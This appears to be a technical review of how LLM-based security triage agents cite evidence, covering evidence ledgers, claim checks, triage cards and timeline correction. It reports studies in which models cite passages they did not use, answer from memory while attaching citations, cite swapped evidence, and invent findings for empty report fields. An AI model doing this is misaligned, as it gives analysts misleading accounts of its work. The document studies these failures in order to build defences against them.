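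Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more careful version of the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also measured how often the model cited each document without the added words, and counted only the difference. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the documents.

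Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the models and the scoring differed. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cited the document may just have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words were in the document.

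*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) concludes that choosing a citation can run in parallel with producing the answer, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the one fairly small model it tested. The researchers ran the model on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The values at the point where the model produced its answer were not among those that affected it most.

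In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models used the passages they retrieved. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in those passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new date must have used the passages, while one that gave the original date must have relied on memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory.

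The rates depend on the size of the change. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. All six models were small by current standards, and nobody can run the researchers' full analysis on closed commercial models because they don't provide the necessary probabilities.

Abbas and colleagues also tried an automated support check, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. The researchers had removed the original date from every passage, and the automated check missed the resulting contradictions. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory had its date in the passage it cited, so a plain text search would have caught all of them. Abbas and colleagues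 argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where memory and documents mostly match, but it doesn't explain the result of this test. For dates, addresses and hashes, a SOC would do better to compare the strings directly.

Documents can also influence an answer without being cited. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed retrieved documents one at a time and observed how the answer changed. In their worked example, seven uncited documents had a noticeable influence and one of the cited documents had little. This is weak evidence, since it is a single example and their method sets the threshold so that about half of the documents count as influential. Still, analysts shouldn't assume that only the cited passages shaped a verdict.

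A passage that supports a claim is a valid justification for it, even if the model did not use the passage to reach the claim. The danger in triage is that a model that has already reached a conclusion will search only for passages that support it.

Minos addresses this danger with a debate. Its prosecutor and defence attorney agents each start from a fixed conclusion and then find citations to support it, but they look for evidence on opposite sides, and a third agent compares the results. Removing the debate cut precision from 0.64 to 0.51, which suggests that it kept Minos from mistaking a fair number of harmless events for attacks.

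### Why it helps to label the model's own knowledge

A model that must cite a document for every statement has to attach one even when it is relying on memory. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. The KNOWN label in Minos lets the model do this.

The label helps an analyst decide what to check and how. They can compare a CTI claim with the report it cites, or look up the technique for a MITRE claim. A KNOWN claim has no source to open, so the analyst has to find evidence elsewhere or treat the claim as a lead. If the verdict depends on that claim, it is probably the best one to check first. Otherwise, the analyst can leave it unchecked.

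Separate labels can also show where a source disagrees with the model's memory. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the altered date from the passage, the date from its memory, and a warning that the source looked wrong. An analyst would want to see both dates, since the threat report may be mistaken or the model's memory may be out of date.

However, the model assigns the labels itself, and Minos can't check KNOWN. A model may produce a claim from memory and label it CTI because a retrieved report happens to agree. The high citation rates for answers from memory suggest that this could be common, although those models had no KNOWN label to use. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the labels with analysts, and a reader may trust a cited claim without opening the source.

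KNOWN claims about the organisation deserve the most suspicion. A model may well have learned in training that administrators use certutil, but almost certainly not that this company's finance staff run it at two in the morning. If a report labels that second claim KNOWN and gives it as a reason to dismiss the alert, the analyst should treat it as a guess until the logs or a colleague confirm it.

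## Citing recorded query results: evidence ledgers and claim checks

Minos can cite a report about how attackers use certutil, but not the log entry that shows someone using it on the finance laptop. An agent can cite that entry only if its software stores what each query returns and gives each item an identifier. This record, kept outside the model, is called an evidence ledger.

Tsegai and colleagues built a ledger into AIDA, their alert triage system. Logz.io, which sells log-management software, describes another ledger in *Part II* (2026), an engineering post about its own alert agent. The post gives no figures for how many errors the checks catch or miss.

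Most of Logz.io's examples come from software operations, such as finding out why errors rose after a new release. Its announcement of the agent, *Upgraded Alert AI Analysis* (2026), also describes production incidents. But according to the product documentation, *AI Agent Analysis*, the agent investigates alerts from the company's SIEM security rules as well.

### How a ledger works

In Logz.io's system, a coordinating agent plans the investigation but has no access to the data. It sends other agents to search the logs, performance measurements and connected systems such as ticketing software. When a search returns a result, the software hashes it, shortens the hash to an identifier such as e:3fa4c1, and records it in the ledger.

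Under Logz.io's "no ID, no claim" rule, the agents must then attach an identifier to every finding, every step in the chain of causes, and every piece of evidence against the conclusion. They must copy each identifier exactly from the search result.

For the finance laptop, an invented ledger might contain these three entries.

| Identifier | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e:3fa4c1 | Logins by the account, 18:00 to 02:00 | Three logins, the last from a new country at 01:52 |
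| e:81b07d | Programs run on the laptop, 01:30 to 02:30 | certutil ran at 02:00 |
| e:c95e20 | Maintenance requests for the laptop, past seven days | No records |

A model is very unlikely to invent a valid identifier by chance. If each of the six characters can take 16 values, as is usual for hashes, there are about 16.8 million possible identifiers. In an investigation with 50 stored results, a random identifier would match one of them about three times in a million. A model is much more likely to copy a real identifier and attach it to the wrong claim.

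### What ordinary code can check

When the report is finished, a conventional program checks that each cited identifier is in the ledger, that its query returned data, and that the report doesn't reuse it for claims it can't support. Suppose the report on the finance laptop states, "An approved maintenance request covers this activity", and cites e:c95e20. The identifier is in the ledger, but the program would flag the claim because its query returned no data.

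A second check covers numbers. Logz.io warns that an analysis can cite real measurements correctly but also contain values invented to fill the gaps between them and make a smoother story. Its program extracts every count, rate and percentage from the report, compares each with the cited result, and labels it grounded, misattributed, fabricated or uncited. If the report listed 12 logins for the account that evening and cited e:3fa4c1, this check should catch the error, because the ledger records three.

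The program also checks the verdict as a whole. If the verdict is that the cause was found but the report contains no supporting findings, the program changes the verdict to "insufficient data" before anyone reads the report.

Claims that something is absent need different treatment because an empty result can be evidence for them. "There is no maintenance request for this laptop" also cites e:c95e20, which is an empty result. A program that rejected every citation of an empty result would reject this true and useful claim.

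*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) deals with this by having the model label each claim by type. A claim that nothing was found passes only if the cited search returned nothing. A claim taken directly from a search result must match the recorded count and details. Other labels, similar to those in Minos, cover inferences, outside sources and statements with no evidence. The software also signs each record with a secret key the model never sees, so the model cannot forge a record.

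Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated exchanges, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system detected 94.2% of references to searches that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found. The scenarios involved general assistant tasks such as searching email, and planted errors are probably easier to detect than the ones agents make in real investigations.

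Even when an agent correctly reports that it found nothing, that finding covers only the data it searched. Logz.io acknowledges that if an agent searches the wrong time period, its report can match the wrong data perfectly. A program can catch this only if someone has specified what the search should cover. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes such a check, which accepts a cited result only if the query succeeded, belongs to the current task, and covers the required entity and dates. The check also repeats any calculation and compares the answers.

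For example, a SOC could require the login search for a certutil alert to cover the previous 24 hours, and reject any conclusion based on only ten minutes of data. Someone would have to write these requirements for each type of alert, which is realistic for common alerts but harder for unfamiliar ones.

Programs can also check exact quotations. *Holmes* (2026) describes an agent that investigates denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic. Each piece of key evidence in its report must include a word-for-word quotation from the data, which a text search can confirm. Holmes also has rules that limit what the agent can conclude. If most of the traffic uses TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before sending data, the agent must not call the incident a reflection attack, in which attackers bounce traffic off other people's servers. A rule like this can catch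 a wrong conclusion even when every quotation is accurate.

None of these checks establishes that a record supports what the agent wrote about it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Actions with Receipts*, using question-answering data. They damaged 16 valid evidence records in nine ways each, for example by changing the quotation or the order of events, and their software rejected all 144 damaged records. But when they tested 16 misleading claims against a simple support rule, which accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the source, the rule accepted all of them.

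The researchers designed those claims to defeat the rule, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would fail in ordinary use. But the weakness is easy to reproduce. For example, "The account failed to log in from a new country at 01:52" shares nearly all its words with a record of a successful login. A stricter rule that also checked for conflicting numbers, names and statements did much better. In a separate test of 384 claims and sources, it wrongly accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims.

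Hu and colleagues also assume that the software recording the evidence is trustworthy. Their checks can reveal that someone altered a record later, but not that it was wrong from the start. Logs can contain text written by an attacker, so a correctly cited record may still be false.

### Whether the analyst sees the citations

Logz.io removes the identifiers before the report reaches an engineer. It calls the citations "working machinery, not homework" and keeps the full version for its own checks and for later audits.

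According to the documentation, users can verify each finding from the query the agent ran, and a separate tab keeps every run with its queries. An analyst can therefore check a claim even if the report has no identifiers, but may first have to work out which query the claim came from, although the ledger already records this.

One reason to hide the identifiers is that a report with a code after every clause is unpleasant to read. Replacing each code with a small link that opens the stored result would solve this without making claims harder to check.

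The analyst needs that link because ordinary code misses some errors. Suppose the report explains the 01:52 login with the claim "The employee was travelling" and cites e:3fa4c1. Ordinary code would accept this because the identifier exists, the query returned data, and the claim contains no number to compare. An analyst who opened the result would see that it doesn't mention travel, but one who had only the clean text would have to search for the evidence or trust the claim.

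Logz.io also has each check at first only record the problems it detects, and measures how well the check performs before letting it change a report. Until then, an engineer could receive a claim that failed a check, with no citation to help them notice the problem.

### Using a second model to check support

Some support checks require interpreting text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that uses a separate model call for this. To judge whether an AI agent has done what a user asked, Sauron goes through a list of requirements, such as "The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total", and decides whether the agent met each one.

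An investigating model searches the agent's recorded actions and the files and data it left behind. It submits its findings one at a time. Each submission consists of a single claim, the type of claim, and a locator that gives the exact place where the evidence is, such as a numbered event or a cell in a spreadsheet. Sauron then handles the claim in four steps:

1. It retrieves the source from the locator. If it can't, it rejects the claim.
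2. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value or the order of two events, a program compares it with the source.
3. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the source, and decides whether the source fully supports the claim. It must reject added facts, unproven causes, and words like "always" that go beyond the source.
4. If the claim fails, Sauron returns it to the investigating model with a reason, and the model can correct it.

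Only claims that pass their checks can count towards a verdict. For the finance laptop, a program could confirm that the login came before the certutil command. The claim "The intruder logged in to steal files" would go to the checking model, which should reject it because a login record doesn't show whether the user was an intruder or why they logged in.

The checking model is not given the investigation so far, which makes it less likely to accept a theory already adopted there. However, both roles use the same underlying model, so they may misread a record in the same way.

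Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 simulated personal-assistant tasks, such as reviewing someone's subscriptions, with 2,586 requirements that people had judged. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for the best existing system. In a second test, Sauron detected 97% of the faults that the researchers had planted in task records and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean copies. A simpler system that received the complete record of the agent's actions detected 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean copies.

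None of these tests involved security alerts. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which also supplied the personal-assistant tasks. However, Sauron also beat its competitors on a public collection of agent errors.

The claim checks explain only part of Sauron's performance. When the researchers turned them off, the F1 score fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. The entire drop in F1 came from removing the checking model. Turning off only the mechanical checks made almost no difference, partly because exact claims were rare and partly because the checking model handled them well. Preventing Sauron from reading the agent's recorded actions lowered the F1 score by 0.15. A SOC with limited money should probably make sure its agent runs the right searches before paying for a second model to check the results.

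This method can miss evidence in long query results because Sauron gives the checking model at most 12,000 characters of source text and cuts the middle out of anything longer. A busy server can log that much in seconds. If the only login from outside the office is in the missing part, the model may accept the claim that every login came from the office. Pointing the locator at individual log entries helps with claims about a single event, but checking a claim about every login requires the complete result.

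For requirements containing words like "all" or "none", Sauron also checks whether the verified claims cover every case or only some. By default, Sauron runs this check only when it is judging at least eight requirements together.

Sauron and the human judges disagreed on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. All but three of these disagreements were about what the requirement meant rather than what the evidence showed. Similarly, two analysts triaging an alert could agree that an account logged in from abroad at 01:52 but disagree about whether that makes the alert malicious.

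### The Android forensic audit

In Sauron, software checks claims during an investigation. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what models write when they are told to cite evidence but no software enforces the instructions.

Forensic examiners recover data from devices and report what it proves, sometimes for use in court. The researchers gave three models evidence from two Android phones. The first set came from a public collection and contained 2,192 checked records, from which the researchers had selected 27 facts that a report should include. The second contained 65 records, mostly technical details about files, from an old LG phone belonging to one of the researchers. The researchers had ruled that none of these records justified a reportable finding, so a good report on this phone would have included no findings.

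In July 2026, three models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-235B) each wrote one report per phone. The researchers instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation, and admit where the evidence was insufficient. They then split the six reports into 612 individual claims and compared each claim with the records.

The researchers used five labels. A supported claim matched the evidence, while a contradicted claim conflicted with it. An unsupported claim had too little evidence but was not directly contradicted. An overstated or incomplete claim went further than the evidence or left out a necessary qualification. They excluded text that made no factual claim.

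| Report | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Gemini | 156 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 203 |
| Public data, Llama | 85 | 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 142 |
| Public data, Qwen | 175 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 202 |
| LG phone, Gemini | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| LG phone, Llama | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| LG phone, Qwen | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
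| All reports | 424 | 163 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 612 |

Of the 171 faulty claims, 163 were unsupported, or 95%. The models rarely contradicted the evidence and mostly added things it didn't show. This is bad news for checks that only look for conflicts, because an unsupported claim may not conflict with anything. (Some of the 163 may have contained invented numbers or names, which a program could catch. Das and colleagues don't give a breakdown.)

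The three models made 65 claims about the LG phone, although there was nothing to report. Only 48 of the claims were factual, and the evidence supported only eight of those. Das and colleagues explain that the models often turned technical records into findings. A file or timestamp on a phone doesn't establish who used the phone or what they intended. Agents could make the same mistake in SOC reports, because a login record shows that someone used an employee's account but doesn't establish who it was.

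The LG case was a deliberate stress test, and the researchers labeled findings "unsupported" partly because they defined a reportable finding strictly. A SOC agent is in a similar situation whenever it investigates an alert and finds nothing of interest. If its report template has a section for key findings, the model may well fill it anyway.

The models did worse at citing evidence than at finding it. All three included all 27 selected facts from the public data. Gemini gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that needed one (89%), and Qwen did so in 145 of 189 (77%). The records supported 85 of Llama's claims, but it gave no valid citations in any of the 135 places that needed one, so readers had no usable reference for checking those claims.

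Some invalid citations may have referred to a real record but used the wrong format, while others may have referred to records that didn't exist. A ledger check would flag both. The model can easily fix the first kind if the software returns the claim to it, as Sauron does.

These results come from six reports, and the models might have written different ones if run again. None of the three models was among the strongest available in July 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B was small and two years old. The labels also depended on the judgement of three doctoral researchers who worked on the study. Their first and second rounds of labelling agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%). The exact rates may not apply to a current SOC agent, but the study does show that telling a model to stay within the evidence can fail badly when nothing checks whether it did.

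### Calculating the share of supported claims

The counts can be reduced to one number, the share of factual claims that the evidence supports. Let *S*, *U*, *C* and *O* be the numbers of supported, unsupported, contradicted, and overstated or incomplete claims. The share is

*S* / (*S* + *U* + *C* + *O*).

For the six Android reports, this is 424 / 595, or 71.3%. Counting the 17 excluded items in the total makes it 424 / 612, or 69.3%.

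Whether to count the excluded items matters more for a single case or model. On the LG phone, the share is 8 / 48 (16.7%) without them and 8 / 65 (12.3%) with them. Llama's share across both phones is 58.6% without them and 52.5% with them, because all 17 came from its report on the LG phone. Leaving them out makes more sense, since a heading or a closing sentence can't be true or false. But a vendor that publishes only the percentage could improve it by excluding unfavorable claims, so it should publish the counts as well.

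A model can also raise a report's score by adding obvious claims. Suppose the evidence supports eight of a report's ten claims. If the model adds ten trivial but true claims, such as the laptop's name and operating system, the share of supported claims rises from 80% to 90%, but the report still contains the same two unsupported claims.

The measure also gives every claim equal weight. A report on the finance laptop could score 95% with 19 supported claims and one invented one, the approved maintenance request, even though its verdict depended on the invented claim. A more useful test for triage would identify the claims the verdict depends on and check whether the evidence supports all of them.

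The share also does not measure completeness. All three models included every selected fact from the public data, but their shares for those reports ranged from 60% to 87%.

### Swapping the evidence

Giving a model the wrong evidence is a simple way to test whether it uses its evidence. Yoo (2026) did this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, with reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify the issues in each passage and cite items from an evidence package. The items described how another model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage internally, such as which concepts appeared to be active.

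In the shuffled version of the test, each passage came with another passage's package. The format stayed the same, and the model received no warning about the swap.

The model averaged 9.65 citations per report when the evidence was wrong, almost as many as the 10.13 when it was right. Human reviewers scored the reports' correctness from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.63 with the wrong evidence and 4.60 with the right evidence. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness despite seriously misusing their evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

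The reports could be mostly right because the model still had the correct passage and could read it. The citations only made the reports look supported. They would also have passed an existence check, since the cited items were in the package. In triage, an agent might similarly guess the correct verdict from the alert and then attach irrelevant query results. A reader who checked only whether the verdict was plausible wouldn't notice.

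Larger models may do better. The evidence was also unusually vague, with labels such as "transparency" that could fit many policies. Log entries name particular machines and accounts, so a program could catch a crude swap by comparing those names with the alert. Yoo didn't test whether human readers would notice the mismatch.

A SOC could adapt the test before buying an agent. The SOC would replay old alerts with query results from other cases, changing the machine names, accounts and times to match, so that the records look right but describe the wrong events. If the agent usually returned the same verdicts with just as many citations, the SOC would have good reason to doubt that the cited records much influenced its verdicts.

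## Triage cards and timelines built from structured evidence

In Yoo's test with swapped evidence, a model cited irrelevant items almost as often as relevant ones. One way to limit this is to have other software select the evidence and put it into fixed fields, so that the language model only turns the fields into sentences. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system that writes incident reports this way.

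### How DeepFaith gets its evidence

DeepFaith builds on two earlier systems by some of the same researchers. One, DeepStage, turns logs into a graph much like the one Minos searches, with links that record which program started another or opened a file. A neural network uses the graph to estimate the probability of each of seven states, which are "no attack" and six attack stages from reconnaissance to data theft. Another model then picks a defensive action, such as disconnecting a machine.

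*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) adds a component that identifies what drove those decisions: the smallest part of the graph that still leads to the same predicted stage, the moments that most influenced the prediction, and the factors behind the choice of action.

DeepFaith converts all of this into four text fields. The table shows them for the paper's example, in which an attacker steals a password on one machine and uses it to reach a database server.

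| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | How likely each attack stage is | Moving between machines, 0.78 |
| Events | The programs, files and connections that mattered | A script read a password file, then a remote-access tool connected to the server |
| Timing | The key moments | 10:32:15 and 10:33:02 |
| Action | The chosen action and the reasons for it | Disconnect the first machine from the network |

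The prompt contains these fields and an instruction not to add unsupported claims. The model, LLaMA-2-13B from 2023, writes a report of at most 256 tokens with a summary, a timeline and a reason for the action. A program then splits the report into claims and compares each one with the fields. If fewer than 80% of the claims match, the model writes the report again.

In the example, the report passes with a score of 0.83. If the report made six claims, that score would mean one had no support, and the recommended action could depend on that claim.

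### What the faithfulness score measures

Phan and colleagues call this score faithfulness, or *F*. As in the Android audit, it is the share of claims that are supported, but they don't explain how their software extracts the claims or decides whether one matches.

The researchers simulated multi-stage attacks in a test network and compared four ways of writing the report. A template put the evidence into ready-made sentences. A plain prompt gave the language model DeepXplain's output without the four fields or the rules. A third method added an instruction to the plain prompt to reason step by step before writing.

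| Method | Faithfulness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.72 | 120 |
| Plain prompt | 0.68 | 180 |
| Plain prompt with reasoning | 0.75 | 200 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 130 |

DeepFaith's timelines were also more accurate by the paper's measure, the share of events whose timestamps appear in the evidence. They scored 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the plain prompt and 0.68 for the prompt with reasoning.

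The final check gives DeepFaith an advantage in this comparison because the check rejects reports with low faithfulness, and the researchers graded the reports on faithfulness. But DeepFaith still scored 0.86 without the check, so most of its lead over the plain prompt must come from the fields and the instructions.

The template's score of 0.72 is hard to explain, because a template only copies from the evidence and nearly all of its claims should match. In a separate analysis of 200 reports, the template had a lower rate of made-up events than DeepFaith (5.2% compared with 6.1%). Phan and colleagues define a made-up event as a claim that matches nothing in the evidence, but they don't reconcile these rates with the template's score. In the 200-report analysis, the template's main weakness was leaving out critical evidence, which it did at a rate of 22.5%.

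A more serious limit is that *F* measures agreement with the evidence fields, which can be wrong. A report that accurately repeats a wrong attack stage still gets full marks. In DeepXplain's own tests, its attack-stage estimates reached an average F1 score of 0.915, so some were wrong.

The fields would also tend to support such a mistake, because DeepXplain selects the events that preserve its prediction. Suppose an administrator's approved maintenance looks like an attack. The approval record doesn't help preserve the prediction, so it probably won't reach the fields, in which case the language model can't mention it. To catch this mistake, an analyst needs a format with a place for evidence against the verdict.

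### A triage card for one alert

A triage card is a fixed-format summary of one alert. The invented card below covers a sign-in to a finance employee's account from a new device and a rule, created afterward, that forwards the account's mail. Malicious forwarding rules are common in business email compromise, according to Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules*. In this fraud, criminals use a work mailbox to steal money, for example by sending customers fake invoices.

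The labels R1 to R7 stand for identifiers in the evidence ledger.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Malicious. Someone other than the employee is probably using the account. |
| Recommended action | Disable the rule, end the account's open sessions, and phone the employee on the number in the staff directory. |
| Findings | The account signed in at 09:12 from a device with no recorded sign-in in the past 90 days (R1). At 09:15, someone created a rule that forwards every message containing "invoice" to an outside address (R2). The rule has forwarded three messages (R3). |
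| Evidence against | Someone approved the sign-in on the employee's phone (R4). The help desk planned to give the employee a new laptop this week (R5). |
| Gaps | R2 doesn't identify the device that created the rule. The agent had no access to the new laptop's serial number and did not check for other kinds of forwarding. No sign-in records arrived for 08:40 to 09:00 (R7). |
| What would change the verdict | Benign, if the employee confirms both the sign-in and the rule by phone. Undetermined, if the rule came before the sign-in, which depends on a clock correction (R6). |

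Each finding reports what one record contains, but the verdict is an interpretation. No record shows that someone else was using the account. The agent inferred this from the order of events and what the rule does.

The card lists the recommended action in its own field because an analyst can reasonably accept the action but reject the verdict. Disabling a rule makes sense even if the chance of fraud is modest, because it is easy to undo. The card suggests a phone call instead of an email because an intruder could read and answer the email.

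Two facts count against the verdict. The new laptop could fully explain the unfamiliar device, though not why invoices should go to an outside address. The approval on the employee's phone is weaker evidence because people sometimes approve logins they didn't start. A report with only a verdict and findings could leave out both facts.

The gaps affect the recommended action as well as the verdict. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious email forwarding activity* lists other ways to forward mail automatically, including organisation-wide rules. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns in *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* that intruders often have several ways to keep access, such as automated workflows or mailbox permissions. If the agent checked only one kind of forwarding, disabling this rule may not stop the theft.

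The last field shows the analyst which check to make first. Reading every record behind this card might take 15 minutes, but a short phone call could settle the case.

### Correcting the order of events

The verdict depends on the rule coming after the sign-in. To check the order, an analyst has to know what each timestamp measures. Humio's *FAQ*, part of the documentation for a log-storage product, distinguishes the time an event happened from the time its record arrived in the log store.

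| Record | Timestamp from the source | Arrival in the SIEM |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from the new device (R1) | 09:12:20 | 09:19:10 |
| Forwarding rule created (R2) | 09:09:40 | 09:16:05 |

In both columns, the rule comes before the sign-in. If that order were right, this sign-in could not have led to the rule. An analyst might dismiss the alert, deciding that the employee had set up the rule on an old laptop and then signed in on the new one.

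Both columns give the wrong order, for different reasons. The arrival times are out of order because the sign-in record took almost seven minutes to reach the SIEM. Delays are common enough that the scheduled detection rules in Microsoft's SIEM wait five minutes for late records before they search, but this record would still have arrived too late.

The source timestamps are misleading because the mail server's clock was slow. Suppose the agent compared it with an accurate clock and found it six minutes behind, give or take 30 seconds (R6). Adding six minutes to the rule's timestamp of 09:09:40 gives 09:15:40. This is 3 minutes 20 seconds after the sign-in, so the sign-in could have led to the rule.

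The closer together two events are, the more precise a clock correction must be to show their order. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) give a test in *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors handle time. If one clock is wrong by at most *a* seconds and the other by at most *b*, analysts can be sure of the order from the timestamps only if they differ by more than *a* + *b* seconds.

If the sign-in service's clock is accurate to one second, the corrected times must differ by more than 31 seconds to establish the order of events. They differ by 200, so the order is certain as long as these limits are right. Without the correction, the mail server's error limit would have to be at least 360 seconds, and the original timestamps differ by only 160. So an agent without a measurement of the clock error should report that the order is unknown.

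The correction also assumes that the mail server's clock was equally slow when someone created the rule. If an administrator had reset the clock in between, the corrected time would be wrong. An attacker who controls a machine may also be able to forge its timestamps, and Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged sequence can be perfectly consistent.

Large clock errors occur. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, where only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Clocks are probably better synchronised today, but Heinzl and Nissl's review found that current graph-based detectors have no stated limit on clock error.

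DeepFaith's timeline check wouldn't catch a slow clock either, because it only compares the report's timestamps with those in the evidence. The two key moments in its example are 47 seconds apart. If they came from two machines whose clocks could each be off by up to 30 seconds, their order would be uncertain.

### The finished timeline

The timeline for the invented alert uses corrected times and marks each entry as observed, inferred or a gap.

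| Time | Status | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40 to 09:00 | Gap | No sign-in records reached the SIEM (R7) |
| 09:12:20 | Observed | The account signed in from a new device (R1) |
| 09:15:40, ± 30 seconds | Observed, time corrected | Someone created the forwarding rule, which the mail server stamped 09:09:40 (R2, R6) |
| 09:15:40, ± 30 seconds | Inferred | The person using the new device created the rule (R1, R2) |
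| 09:27:10, ± 30 seconds | Observed, time corrected | The rule forwarded the first of three messages, which the mail server stamped 09:21:10 (R3, R6) |
| After 09:27:10 | Inferred | Someone outside the company has read the invoices (R3) |

The original timestamps stay in the table so that an analyst can redo the correction or look up the record.

The inferred entries need their own label because they follow so naturally from the observed ones. Heinzl and Nissl describe a similar case in which an attacker reads a password on one machine, someone logs in to another, and data leaves the second machine. The logs can record all three events without showing that the login used the stolen password or that the data came from the first machine. Similarly, the mail server's record shows that someone created a rule but not which device they used.

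Correct timestamps can't close this gap, because the employee could have created the rule at 09:15 on the old laptop while an unrelated sign-in took place on the new one. A record tying the rule to the new device's session would be much better evidence, and just as useful if both clocks were wrong.

The first row affects how an analyst should read the second. Without it, the sign-in at 09:12 appears to be the device's first, but there could have been an earlier one during the missing 20 minutes.

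### Raw data compared with cards

Some evidence suggests that models write better reports from a card than from raw data, but it comes from housing finance. Many tenants in South Korea pay their landlord a large deposit, called jeonse, and a public institution guarantees its return. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) presents a system that forecasts how often these guarantees will fail in each region and uses a language model to explain the forecast to analysts.

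Kim and Hwang tested eight language models on 24 synthetic cases. In the raw-data version, a model received 25 months of figures, the forecast, and some past cases for comparison. The evidence card added labelled fields for the main driver of risk, the most important period, the direction of change, similar cases and caveats. A third version, the structured draft, also set the order in which the report had to present this evidence.

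The table shows how often full reports passed four automated checks.

| Check | Raw data | Evidence card | Structured draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main driver | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mentions the most important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Gives the exact figures for the change | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Handles the high-risk comparison correctly | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

Across four kinds of question, the average quality score rose from 5.82 out of 10 with raw data to 6.71 with the card. Weaker models gained the most. EXAONE, a small local model, rose from 2.15 to 4.09, while GPT-4o rose only from 8.56 to 8.77. Today's strongest models are much stronger than any of these and may gain even less.

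The checks treat whatever is on the card as correct. A model given a card that names the main driver gets credit for repeating it, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The results are good evidence that a card makes a model report the chosen evidence more reliably, but not that the software chose the right evidence.

The forecasts behind such a report can be wrong. In a separate test on real data, Kim and Hwang's forecasting model identified 14 of the 25 cases with the highest failure rates. Two versions that penalized overly low forecasts more heavily identified 15 and 22, but Kim and Hwang decided against them because analysts would have had many more cases to review. The language model can't correct a missed case, because its instructions forbid it to change the forecast.

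### What a fixed format costs

A short label can hide the facts an analyst needs. In one of Kim and Hwang's cases, the recent failure rate was 32.92% and the forecast was 23.71%, so the system labelled the direction "Down". The label was accurate, but nearly one guarantee in four was still expected to fail, and other figures supported keeping the case under review. Someone who read only the label might have closed it. A one-word verdict on an alert could mislead an analyst in the same way, so it makes sense to show the strongest evidence against the verdict next to it.

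Some evidence doesn't fit any of a card's fields. Suppose two other finance employees also acquired invoice-forwarding rules that morning. That would make an attack on the department much more likely, but the invented card covers one account and has no field for related alerts. The agent might omit the fact or put it under a heading where nobody would look for it. Adding a field for related alerts would fix this case, but other cases will have evidence that still doesn't fit. A card therefore needs an "other evidence" field that includes record identifiers, as the other fields do.

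Empty fields cause the opposite problem, because a model may invent something to fill them, as the models in the Android audit did when a phone contained nothing to report. If a card requires evidence against the verdict, a model that has found none might write, "The employee has a good security record", without checking any such record.

To prevent this, the format has to accept "none found", with a list of the searches run, as a complete answer. Software can then reject any other entry that lacks an identifier. A model can still cite a real but irrelevant record to fill the space, so an analyst has to judge whether the evidence is relevant.

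### How much text an analyst needs

A card with more fields takes longer to read. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few short points can replace a long chain of reasoning. Its system, AIDR, gives an alert a risk level, a threat type and three to five single-sentence reasons.

The researchers trained AIDR on shortened explanations of the known answer for each alert. A language model first wrote each explanation in 10 to 15 steps. Software then estimated how strongly each step affected the probability of the answer and kept the steps with the most influence relative to their length.

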